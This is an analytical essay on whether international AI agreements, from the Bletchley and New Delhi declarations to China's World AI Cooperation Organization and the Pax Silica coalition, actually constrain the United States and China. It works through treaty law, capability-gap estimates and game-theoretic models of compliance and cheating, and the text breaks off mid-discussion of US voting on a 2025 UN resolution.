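# Whether international AI agreements constrain the states that build the most capable systems

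## What it means to constrain a state, and which states build the most capable AI

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), called *accords* here, are texts in which governments jointly set out how they will develop, use or regulate AI systems. Some create legal duties, while others only record shared intentions. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are almost all in the United States and China, with those in China some months behind, so these two countries are the leading states. An accord's membership does not settle whether it works, because many governments can join without anything changing in either leading state, and an accord can, at least in principle, change what a leading state does without that state ever joining.

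### How a state becomes bound

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) contains the rules for making treaties that states drew up in 1969. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, protocol or pact is therefore a treaty if it creates duties in international law.

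Negotiators first settle the wording. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state can therefore be outvoted on a clause, but the agreement binds it only if it consents.

A state can consent to be bound by a treaty by signing it, if the treaty gives signature that effect. Large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, in which a government confirms to the other states that it consents, often after a vote in its legislature. A state that has signed but not ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state that never signed can often consent in a single step, called accession.

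Ratification does not always start a treaty's obligations either. A treaty enters into force on the terms set out in its text, commonly after a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent first. Britain deposited its ratification of the Vienna Convention on 25 June 1971, but it did not become a party until the Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980. A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. All other states are non-parties, usually including those that have only signed.

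A state can also join a treaty on altered terms by making a reservation, a statement made when signing or joining that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provision for that state. Suppose a treaty capped training compute, the number of computing operations used to train an AI model, and one state joined with a reservation for military systems. Reservations are reciprocal, so any party that accepted this one would be obliged toward that state to cap only its own civilian systems. Silence for twelve months normally counts as acceptance. Negotiators can prohibit reservations in the treaty's text, and even if they don't, a state may not make a reservation that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose.

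Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to. A state that is not a party has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents. However, a treaty rule can bind non-parties indirectly by becoming customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do because they think the law requires it.

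Governments often endorse a political declaration at a summit with a signing ceremony, but unlike a treaty, it creates no legal duties. An example is the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led text of December 2025 on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as nonbinding and counts 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. When a news story says a government "signed" such a text, the word does not have its Vienna Convention meaning, because no ratification or entry into force follows. A government that ignores a declaration may lose some credibility, but it breaches no treaty and can withdraw without a formal procedure.

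Whether an agreement is legally binding does not determine whether it changes what states do. A declaration might lead a government to change its policy, and a treaty might not change any party's behavior even if all of them have ratified it.

### Constraint and the selection effect

Constraint is the difference between what a state does under an agreement and what it would have done without it. For training compute, let *x*₀ be the compute that developers in a state would use for their largest model without an agreement, and *x*₁ the compute they use with one. The constraint is *x*₀ − *x*₁. The state complies when *x*₁ ≤ *L*, where *L* is the agreed limit. This test does not involve *x*₀, so even a perfect compliance record cannot by itself show that the agreement changed what the state did.

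Suppose ten states are offered an agreement that limits training compute to 100 units per model. Six would stay under the limit anyway, perhaps because none of their companies could afford to exceed it. The other four intend to train models at 300 units each. The six join and the four stay out, so compliance among members is 100%. Comparing members with outsiders makes the agreement look even more effective, since every member is under the limit and every outsider is over it. Yet the agreement has no effect, because all ten states are doing what they would have done without it.

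The selection effect is the tendency of states to join agreements they would have obeyed anyway, which makes the agreements appear to constrain them.

If one of the four heavy users joins the agreement and cuts its largest training run from 300 units to 150, but no further, it is in breach because 150 is over the limit. The compliance rate then falls from 100% to six in seven, or about 86%. The usual measure of success therefore gets worse, even though the agreement has reduced total training compute for the first time, by 150 units.

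Real agreements may have effects, but showing one requires an estimate of *x*₀, what the state would have done without the agreement. Nobody can observe *x*₀, so researchers infer it from what the state was doing or planning before it joined, whether its conduct changed around the date the obligation began, or what similar states that stayed out did. Expensive steps are stronger evidence than cheap ones, because a government that scraps equipment it has already paid for probably would not have scrapped it otherwise. These inferences can still be wrong. A government may join because it has already decided to change course, in which case the timing fits even though the agreement did little. Or it may announce an ambitious program mainly to trade it away, and then the difference between the announced program and what it actually does overstates the constraint.

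### The leading states

In the ten-state example everything turned on whether the four heavy users were in. For AI the heavy users number two.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is by a 40-member panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess the technology. It reports that 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of specialized chips for training and running models. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 everywhere else.

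The computing shares cover only known clusters, and they record where the machines are, which is not always where the users are. Chinese companies have been renting capacity in data centers elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though the US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on that trade. China's 15% may therefore understate the computing power its developers could use, but the ranking is not in doubt. If every one of the 193 United Nations member states except the United States and China joined an accord, its 191 parties would have only about a tenth of this computing power on their territory.

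How far China trails is harder to say, because the answer depends heavily on the measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. Its evaluators ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields ranging from mathematics to hacking. They then borrowed a method from exam research, in which each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

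*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting this to the results places all the models on one scale of ability. DeepSeek's model landed near GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the same model looked about as good as American models only two months old. Two scores in CAISI's evaluation suggest how both results could have been reported honestly. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each scored 96% on a 2024 university mathematics contest. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's 78%. The contest scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better. Questions from a public test may also have leaked into the training data, which is less likely with an unpublished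 one. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, so a reader might reasonably discount its figure a little, but its evaluators committed to their tests before they had the results.

Private measurements support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a shorter gap for models whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed models, based on when they first reached its score.

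The estimates of ninety-three days and eight months do not really conflict, because they concern different models, seven months apart, on different tests. The true gap also shrinks suddenly when a strong Chinese model comes out and widens with the next American release, so a measurement from a single date can mislead where an average would not. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. In November 2026 the best American model scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's widely used index and the best Chinese one scored 47, but Tom's Hardware notes that the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. User preferences can also give a different result from tests. In July 2026 the earlier Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, as reported in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns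 AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

China seems to be three to eight months behind the United States, based on test results. Those results cover only models that companies have released, so they don't show who is ahead in unreleased models. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the main thing holding China back, which would fit the two countries' lopsided shares of computing power.

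The size of the American lead affects what each side would give up by agreeing to a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes the lead to be about seven months and suggests that the incentives of states entering such an agreement may depend sensitively on its size.

### States promise, companies build

Private firms, not governments, train the most capable AI systems. The United Nations panel found that private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025 and that they make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies also own most of the hardware. The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek on the Chinese side.

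A treaty between states does not usually bind companies directly. If the United States accepted a cap on training compute, its own agencies could comply without doing anything, but the cap would have no effect until the government made OpenAI and other developers comply too. The same is true of the Chinese government and Moonshot. The agreement has to constrain the government, and the government has to constrain the developer, and either step can fail. A government that lacked the legal power to enforce the cap would still be in breach, because domestic law is no excuse for violating a treaty, but the training run would go ahead.

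### Three patterns of membership

Older treaties on other dangerous or sensitive matters have a longer record than AI agreements do, and they differ in whether and how the strongest states took part. Those states stayed outside the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, so its members' good behavior is little evidence about the states that matter most. This is almost exactly the situation in the ten-state example. The nuclear-armed powers of the 1960s did eventually join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but on privileged terms that let them keep their weapons, so it is unclear how much the treaty required of them beyond what they were already willing to do. In the naval and nuclear arms agreements of the twentieth century, rival powers accepted limits in exchange for limits on each other. Constraint should be easiest to detect when such a limit is lower than what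 a state was already building toward.

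## Which AI accords the United States and China have joined

AI accords do not yet closely match any of those three patterns. Governments concluded at least eleven notable accords between February 2023 and November 2026. The United States joined eight and China joined five, but only three included both. Ten of the eleven are nonbinding political declarations or statements.

| Accord | Date | Binding? | What it asks | United States | China | Members |
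|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action (military AI) | Feb 2023 | No | Develop and use military AI responsibly | In | In | More than 50 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | No | Cooperate on identifying the risks of the most capable AI | In | In | 28 and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | No | Work toward shared thresholds for severe risks | In | Out | 27 and the EU |
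| REAIM Blueprint for Action (military AI) | Sept 2024 | No | Keep humans responsible for military AI | In | Out | More than 60 |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | No | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Out | In | About 60 |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Dec 2025 | No | Cooperate on secure supply chains | In (sponsor) | Out | 24 by June 2026 |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (military AI) | Feb 2026 | No | Follow 20 principles on command, testing and oversight | Out | Out | 45 |
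| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | No | Widen access to AI and its benefits | In | In | 86 to 91, depending on the count |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | No | Favor growth in AI policy | In (sponsor) | Out | 35 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | July 2026 | Yes, once in force | Set up a body for cooperation on AI | Out | In (sponsor, has ratified) | 38 signatories |
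| San Francisco Declaration | Nov 2026 | No | Protect AI technology and infrastructure from hostile actors | In (sponsor) | Out | 10 |

The leading states sponsored four of these accords, which inflates their totals, especially the American one. The United States joined five of the seven accords that other governments sponsored, and China joined four.

### The summit declarations

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries and the European Union that endorsed it recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify risks together and develop policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration sets no limits on models, no deadlines and no reporting requirements, so a government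 could honor it without changing its plans.

It may still have had some effect. During the summit, the US government announced an AI safety institute, which was later renamed CAISI and tested DeepSeek's model. The summit may have prompted the announcement, since ministers like to have something to announce at such events. But President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety two days earlier, so Washington was probably moving in this direction anyway. The institute also has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

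The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went slightly further. In a joint statement, ministers agreed only to work toward shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Such thresholds are more demanding than a general concern because an outsider can check whether a model has crossed them. China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not endorse the statement, for reasons that remain unclear. Sixteen companies made their own safety commitments at the same summit.

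At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and China reversed their earlier positions. China endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with India and most of Europe, while the United States and Britain refused. It contained less on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration and more on access, jobs and energy use. The United States seems to have refused because the statement involved too much governance, and Britain because it involved too little. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

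A year later both of them endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, in New Delhi, and so did China. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes a nonbinding text with few operational details and broad aims, such as wider access to AI and more use of it in health care and education. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists the text's seven themes, which include skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. Governments did not promise to limit anything under any of them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that the official outcome did not include these risks. Companies made two voluntary commitments in New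 Delhi, to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages.

Published counts of New Delhi's endorsers range from 86 to 91. Nolan's total of 88, from 23 February, includes international organizations, so if two of the endorsers were organizations, the number of countries would be 86. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries plus the European Union, 90 in all, in an article it updated on 26 February. Late endorsements probably explain the rest of the difference. A declaration on military AI from a summit Spain hosted that month also gained ten names after the summit closed.

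The United States rejected the Paris declaration but endorsed the New Delhi one under the same president. The change is hard to explain by what the texts required, since neither required anything. Nor had the United States become more supportive of global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected centralized oversight in his New Delhi speech and urged other countries to build on American technology. But the Indian government presented its declaration as a consensus about growth that respected national sovereignty, which was much closer to Washington's own language. Refusing to endorse it would also have been awkward because India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, on the sidelines of the summit.

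### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the three outcome documents. The United States and China endorsed the first, from The Hague. The United States also endorsed the second, from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the third, from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026.

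Support from other states fell too. More than 50 countries had endorsed the 2023 text and more than 60 the 2024 text. Delegations from 85 countries came to A Coruña, but only 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. RSIS counted 40 later that month. The list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45, about a quarter below the 2024 level:

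- Europe: Albania, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- Turkey and the Caucasus: Armenia, Georgia and Turkey
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
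- Africa: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal
- The Americas: Canada, Chile, Ecuador and Panama

Like the United States and China, Russia, India and Israel have not joined. Neither have Poland and the three Baltic countries, all of which border Russia. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". He said they want responsible restrictions but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on.

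The restrictions were mild. Endorsers affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing and operator training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what to share. An expert commission set up by the REAIM process wanted more, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the final text left this out, along with proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

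The United States and China still did not join after the nuclear proposal was left out. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing policies more concrete than before, even if they were not legally binding. Delegates also blamed the quarrel between the United States and its European allies, which had sharpened over Greenland. That quarrel explains the American absence better than the Chinese one, since China had already dropped out in 2024, when transatlantic relations were good. The subject matter does not fully explain China's choice that year either. The 2024 text included a line on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi Jinping affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with President Biden.

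RSIS argues that REAIM could survive without the leading states, because middle powers founded it and can keep it going. The 45 endorsers may well learn from comparing how they test and supervise their systems. But the armed forces of the United States and China have promised nothing under the 2026 text, so it could affect them only indirectly, for instance through what allies demand when they buy or share equipment.

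### The United Nations panel and dialogue

A week after the A Coruña summit, the General Assembly voted on the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, whose figures on computing power appear above. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one and lost 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

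The American delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The panel only reviews research. It cannot regulate developers or inspect data centers, and when its co-chairs presented its first report in July, they declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize its evidence. The American objection makes more sense as opposition to the UN having any role in AI than as a response to the panel's current work, since a body that begins with reports could later acquire other tasks.

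American allies did not follow the United States. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. China also backed it, and its delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries acquire their own skills, computing power and AI systems) as a core issue.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs instead of a negotiated declaration, so no government had to accept or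 reject a text. The General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The written submissions before the meeting are more informative than the speeches. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. Most governments at the United Nations, then, want a share of what the leading states build and are not asking them to build less. This helps explain the kind of organization China has offered these governments.

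### A Chinese organization and an American coalition

The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's project and the only accord in the table that takes the form of a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, 38 states had signed and China had become the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

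Chinese officials describe every signatory as a founding member, but signing alone probably did not make them parties, since China later ratified. In November the Foreign Ministry was still talking about getting the organization started.

The agreement covers the organization's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. A council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The organization's first priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and the third is to support the United Nations. None of the provisions that Chinese officials have described limits what a member may build or release. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*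 (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV News, relays an assurance that membership will bring no "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a country's AI development and that members remain free to work with anyone else.

China has ratified a binding AI treaty but, as far as anyone can tell, has not agreed to limit its own developers. Other members do not seem to have accepted limits either. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks the organization mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries. If that is right, it barely constrains China, which would be doing the same things anyway. But she thinks it might improve safety by encouraging stricter testing as Chinese models spread, since some studies have found that the leading ones are easier to trick into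 unsafe behavior than comparable Western models. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects China to use the organization to influence others, by training officials and setting technical standards until its own approach looks like normal practice.

The US State Department coordinates the Pax Silica coalition. The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes reliable supply chains as a condition of the members' shared economic security. Ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at the second summit in June 2026, and 35 states signed a looser statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the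 coalition but acknowledges complaints that it is nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

On 15 November 2026 the United States went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members took part. The declaration, published in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials and knowledge behind AI whose theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. It defines critical infrastructure as the ports, networks, energy systems and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend. The signatories declared that protecting both is a shared task and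 resolved to set up working groups. Three days later the groups were still only proposals, and officials had been discussing what the groups might deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

The declaration does not cap American training compute or delay any American model. The members agreed to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own rules, and the restrictions apply to outsiders. The text does not name China, but Beijing saw itself as the target. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, quotes a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objecting to "exclusive groupings". On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department also released its rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through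 data centers in third countries. That rule restricts China far more directly than the declaration does, and Washington needed no accord to issue it. The declaration will probably constrain the smaller signatories, if anyone. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia may now find it harder to host Chinese customers.

Joining one camp does not prevent a state from joining the other. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the agreement for China's organization three weeks later. It evidently did not think the two imposed serious and conflicting duties, which would have made joining both difficult.

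### Do leading states join whatever asks little?

Judging from the table, the leading states seem to join accords that require little and avoid those that require a lot. The 2023 Call to Action on military AI fits this pattern. The United States and China both endorsed it, even though weapons are where one would expect them to protect their freedom of action most. But it required little, because each government could decide what responsible use meant for its own forces. This case supports the idea that an accord's requirements matter more than its subject in whether these states join.

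The United States and China do not always join AI accords, even those that demand little of them. The United States refused to sign the nonbinding statement at the 2025 Paris summit, then opposed a panel that only writes reports and stayed out of a military declaration that had a national security exemption. China had declined two nonbinding texts in 2024.

The change of American president explains more of the US record than the wording of the accords does. The United States joined all four accords in the table from before January 2025, each convened by another government. Since then it has joined one of three such accords, the New Delhi Declaration, and has sponsored three of its own. China has had the same leader throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain its choices. It has favored texts about access and development, such as those of Paris and New Delhi, and declined one about thresholds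 for severe risk. That would fit its wish to speak for poorer countries, but it also endorsed Bletchley, which was mostly about risk. Seven cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

The other half of the pattern, that leading states avoid demanding accords, is plausible but almost untested, because no text in the table would have required the United States or China to stop or delay anything it was known to be planning. The nearest candidate for a demanding accord is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty that is not in the table. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* reports that the United States signed it in 2024, although a signature alone did not make the country a party. The texts in the table are undemanding partly because diplomats who want both leading states to join have a strong reason to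 remove demanding clauses before anyone votes.

A state's actions after joining an accord are better evidence of whether it is constrained than the fact that it joined. In January 2025, after the United States had joined the Bletchley Declaration, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Revoking the order did not breach the declaration or require the United States to withdraw from it.

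## Why leading states accept weak agreements and avoid demanding ones

The Bletchley Declaration is easy to keep because it requires so little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many other treaties also require little, so their good compliance records are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem.

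### Depth and participation

Downs and colleagues argued that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require only a small departure from what governments would have done anyway. The size of that departure is the treaty's depth. A deeper treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold. Governments that cannot or do not want to make such a threat settle for a shallow treaty, and nearly everyone complies with it. Other scholars had inferred that punishment matters little, since states mostly comply even though violators are rarely punished. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance is high and punishment rare, but rejected that inference.

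A shallow agreement, whose text requires little of its members, can have a perfect compliance record even if every state joins and there is no selection effect.

An agreement's depth also affects who joins. In the earlier example, four heavy users of computing power each plan to train models at 300 units. Suppose the first would give up at most 20 units for the sake of an agreement, the second 60, the third 120 and the fourth 250.

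| Cap on training compute | Cut required of each heavy user | Heavy users that join | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 240 | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| 180 | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

All four states accept a cap of 280 units, but it produces the smallest total cut. A cap of 180 units produces the largest, though only two of the four accept it. At 100 units, so few states remain that the total cut is smaller than at 180. A diplomat who measures success by the number of members will choose the 280-unit cap.

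The best-known scholars on the other side, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they join. A government has usually spent years negotiating terms it can accept. Once the treaty is in force, ministries treat it as standing policy because deciding each time whether to comply would take too much work, and officials also feel some obligation to keep the state's word. Chayes and Chayes blamed noncompliance more often on vague wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time needed to make changes at home than on deliberate cheating. They therefore preferred reporting, technical help and dispute settlement to sanctions, which are costly and which governments rarely impose.

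Both views predict high compliance with little punishment, so the compliance record cannot settle the argument. A deep treaty that rivals kept without any threat of punishment would support Chayes and Chayes, but there is no such treaty on AI yet. Their view seems most useful for the period after a government has accepted a real limit, when it may try to comply but fail because it lacks the legal power to control its own companies. It explains less about why a government would accept the limit.

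### How large an agreement can hold itself together

A state's willingness to cut depends on what the others do, but the table above treats it as fixed. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many states can sustain an agreement when no higher authority can punish them. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A simple version of his model needs only two quantities.

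Each state either restrains itself or does not. Restraint costs the state *c* and gives every state, itself included, a benefit *b*. For AI, the cost might be lost revenue and military advantage, and the benefit a lower risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. Because *b* is less than *c*, no state restrains itself alone. If *k* states form a coalition and decide together, each member's restraint brings the coalition a total benefit of *kb*, so the members restrain themselves only if

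*kb* ≥ *c*.

The stable size, *k*\*, is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*.

Suppose there are ten states, and each state that restrains itself provides a benefit of *b* = 1 to every state, itself included, and gives up *c* = 3.5. Then *c*/*b* is 3.5 and the stable coalition has four members, meaning that no state gains by leaving or joining. Each member receives 4 and gives up 3.5, for a gain of 0.5, while each of the six outsiders receives 4 and gives up nothing. If a member left, the remaining three would each receive 3 and give up 3.5, so they would stop restraining themselves and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. If an outsider joined, it would receive 5 and give up 3.5, which would leave it with 1.5 instead of 4.

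A coalition of five would not last, because any member could leave, knowing that the other four would carry on, and raise its gain from 1.5 to 4.

The stable coalition yields a total gain of 26 units: 2 for its members and 24 for the outsiders, which do nothing. If all ten states restrained themselves, each would gain 6.5 units, for a total of 65. States acting in their own interest therefore get 40% of the available gain.

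Raising the cost of restraint enlarges the stable coalition. At *c* = 9.5, all ten states join because the agreement would end if even one left. But each gains only 0.5, so the agreement is worth just 5 units more than no agreement. At *c* = 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85 units, but the stable coalition has only two members and produces 17. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements attract many members mainly when they improve little on having no agreement.

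For the most capable AI, the number of states that matter is closer to two than to ten. With two builders, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1.5, the stable coalition includes both, which sounds much better. The table gives state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B restrains itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. But if A keeps its promise, B can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1 by breaking its own. In Barrett's model, the other member responds to a violation immediately, so B never gets that payoff, but real states can respond only to violations they detect.

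Suppose B cheats in secret for a share *s* of the agreement's intended life, after which A finds out and both race. B receives 1 while the secret lasts and 0 afterward, so its average payoff is *s*, compared with 0.5 if it had kept its promise. B therefore gains by cheating if it can hide the breach for more than half the period. If restraint lowered each side's payoff by 1.9 instead of 1.5, honest cooperation would earn each side only 0.1, and A would have to catch B within the first tenth. This illustrates Downs and colleagues' point about depth, that the more the parties give up by accepting a limit, the better they have to be at detecting and answering a breach. The calculation assumes that A can return to the race with no lasting disadvantage. If B keeps its head start, A has to catch it sooner.

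### When one state leads, or fears the race

The United States is ahead of China by some months, so a cap at the same level for both would probably hurt the Americans more, since they would give up their lead as well as the models themselves. If *b* is still 1 but restraint sets the leader back 2.2 and the follower only 1.2, then mutual restraint gives the follower a net gain of 0.8 and the leader a net loss of 0.2. The leader therefore refuses, even though the two of them together would be 0.6 better off. A concession from the follower worth between 0.2 and 0.8 would make the agreement attractive to both. The follower could pay money, accept stricter inspection, or give way in some other dispute.

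A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead and keep China from catching up, so China would want a concession in return. The two governments could therefore fail to agree on a limit even if both thought slowing down was worthwhile.

The problem changes more fundamentally if a government fears the race itself more than it fears losing. Suppose one state racing is enough to create the danger, avoiding that danger is worth 2 to each state, and restraint still lowers a state's payoff by 1.5. Mutual restraint then gives each state 0.5. If only one state races, it gains nothing, because the danger arrives anyway, and its rival is left with −1.5. Neither state has a reason to cheat on a partner it trusts, but each still has a strong reason to race if it suspects the other of racing. Inspections would serve to reassure both states, and the agreement could hold without much threat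 of punishment.

If a government believed that slowing down on its own would reduce the danger it faced by enough to outweigh what it gave up, it would do so without an agreement. An agreement on the same limit could therefore be impossible, difficult or unnecessary, depending on how much danger leaders believe they face. These beliefs can change quickly, and outsiders mostly have to infer them from what governments say.

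### The reasons the two governments give

Barrett's model explains why a leading state would avoid a burdensome limit, but not why it would refuse a text that requires almost nothing of it, as the United States did in November 2025 with a United Nations resolution on AI in the military domain. The resolution's main practical effect was to arrange a three-day exchange of views among governments. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but it voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

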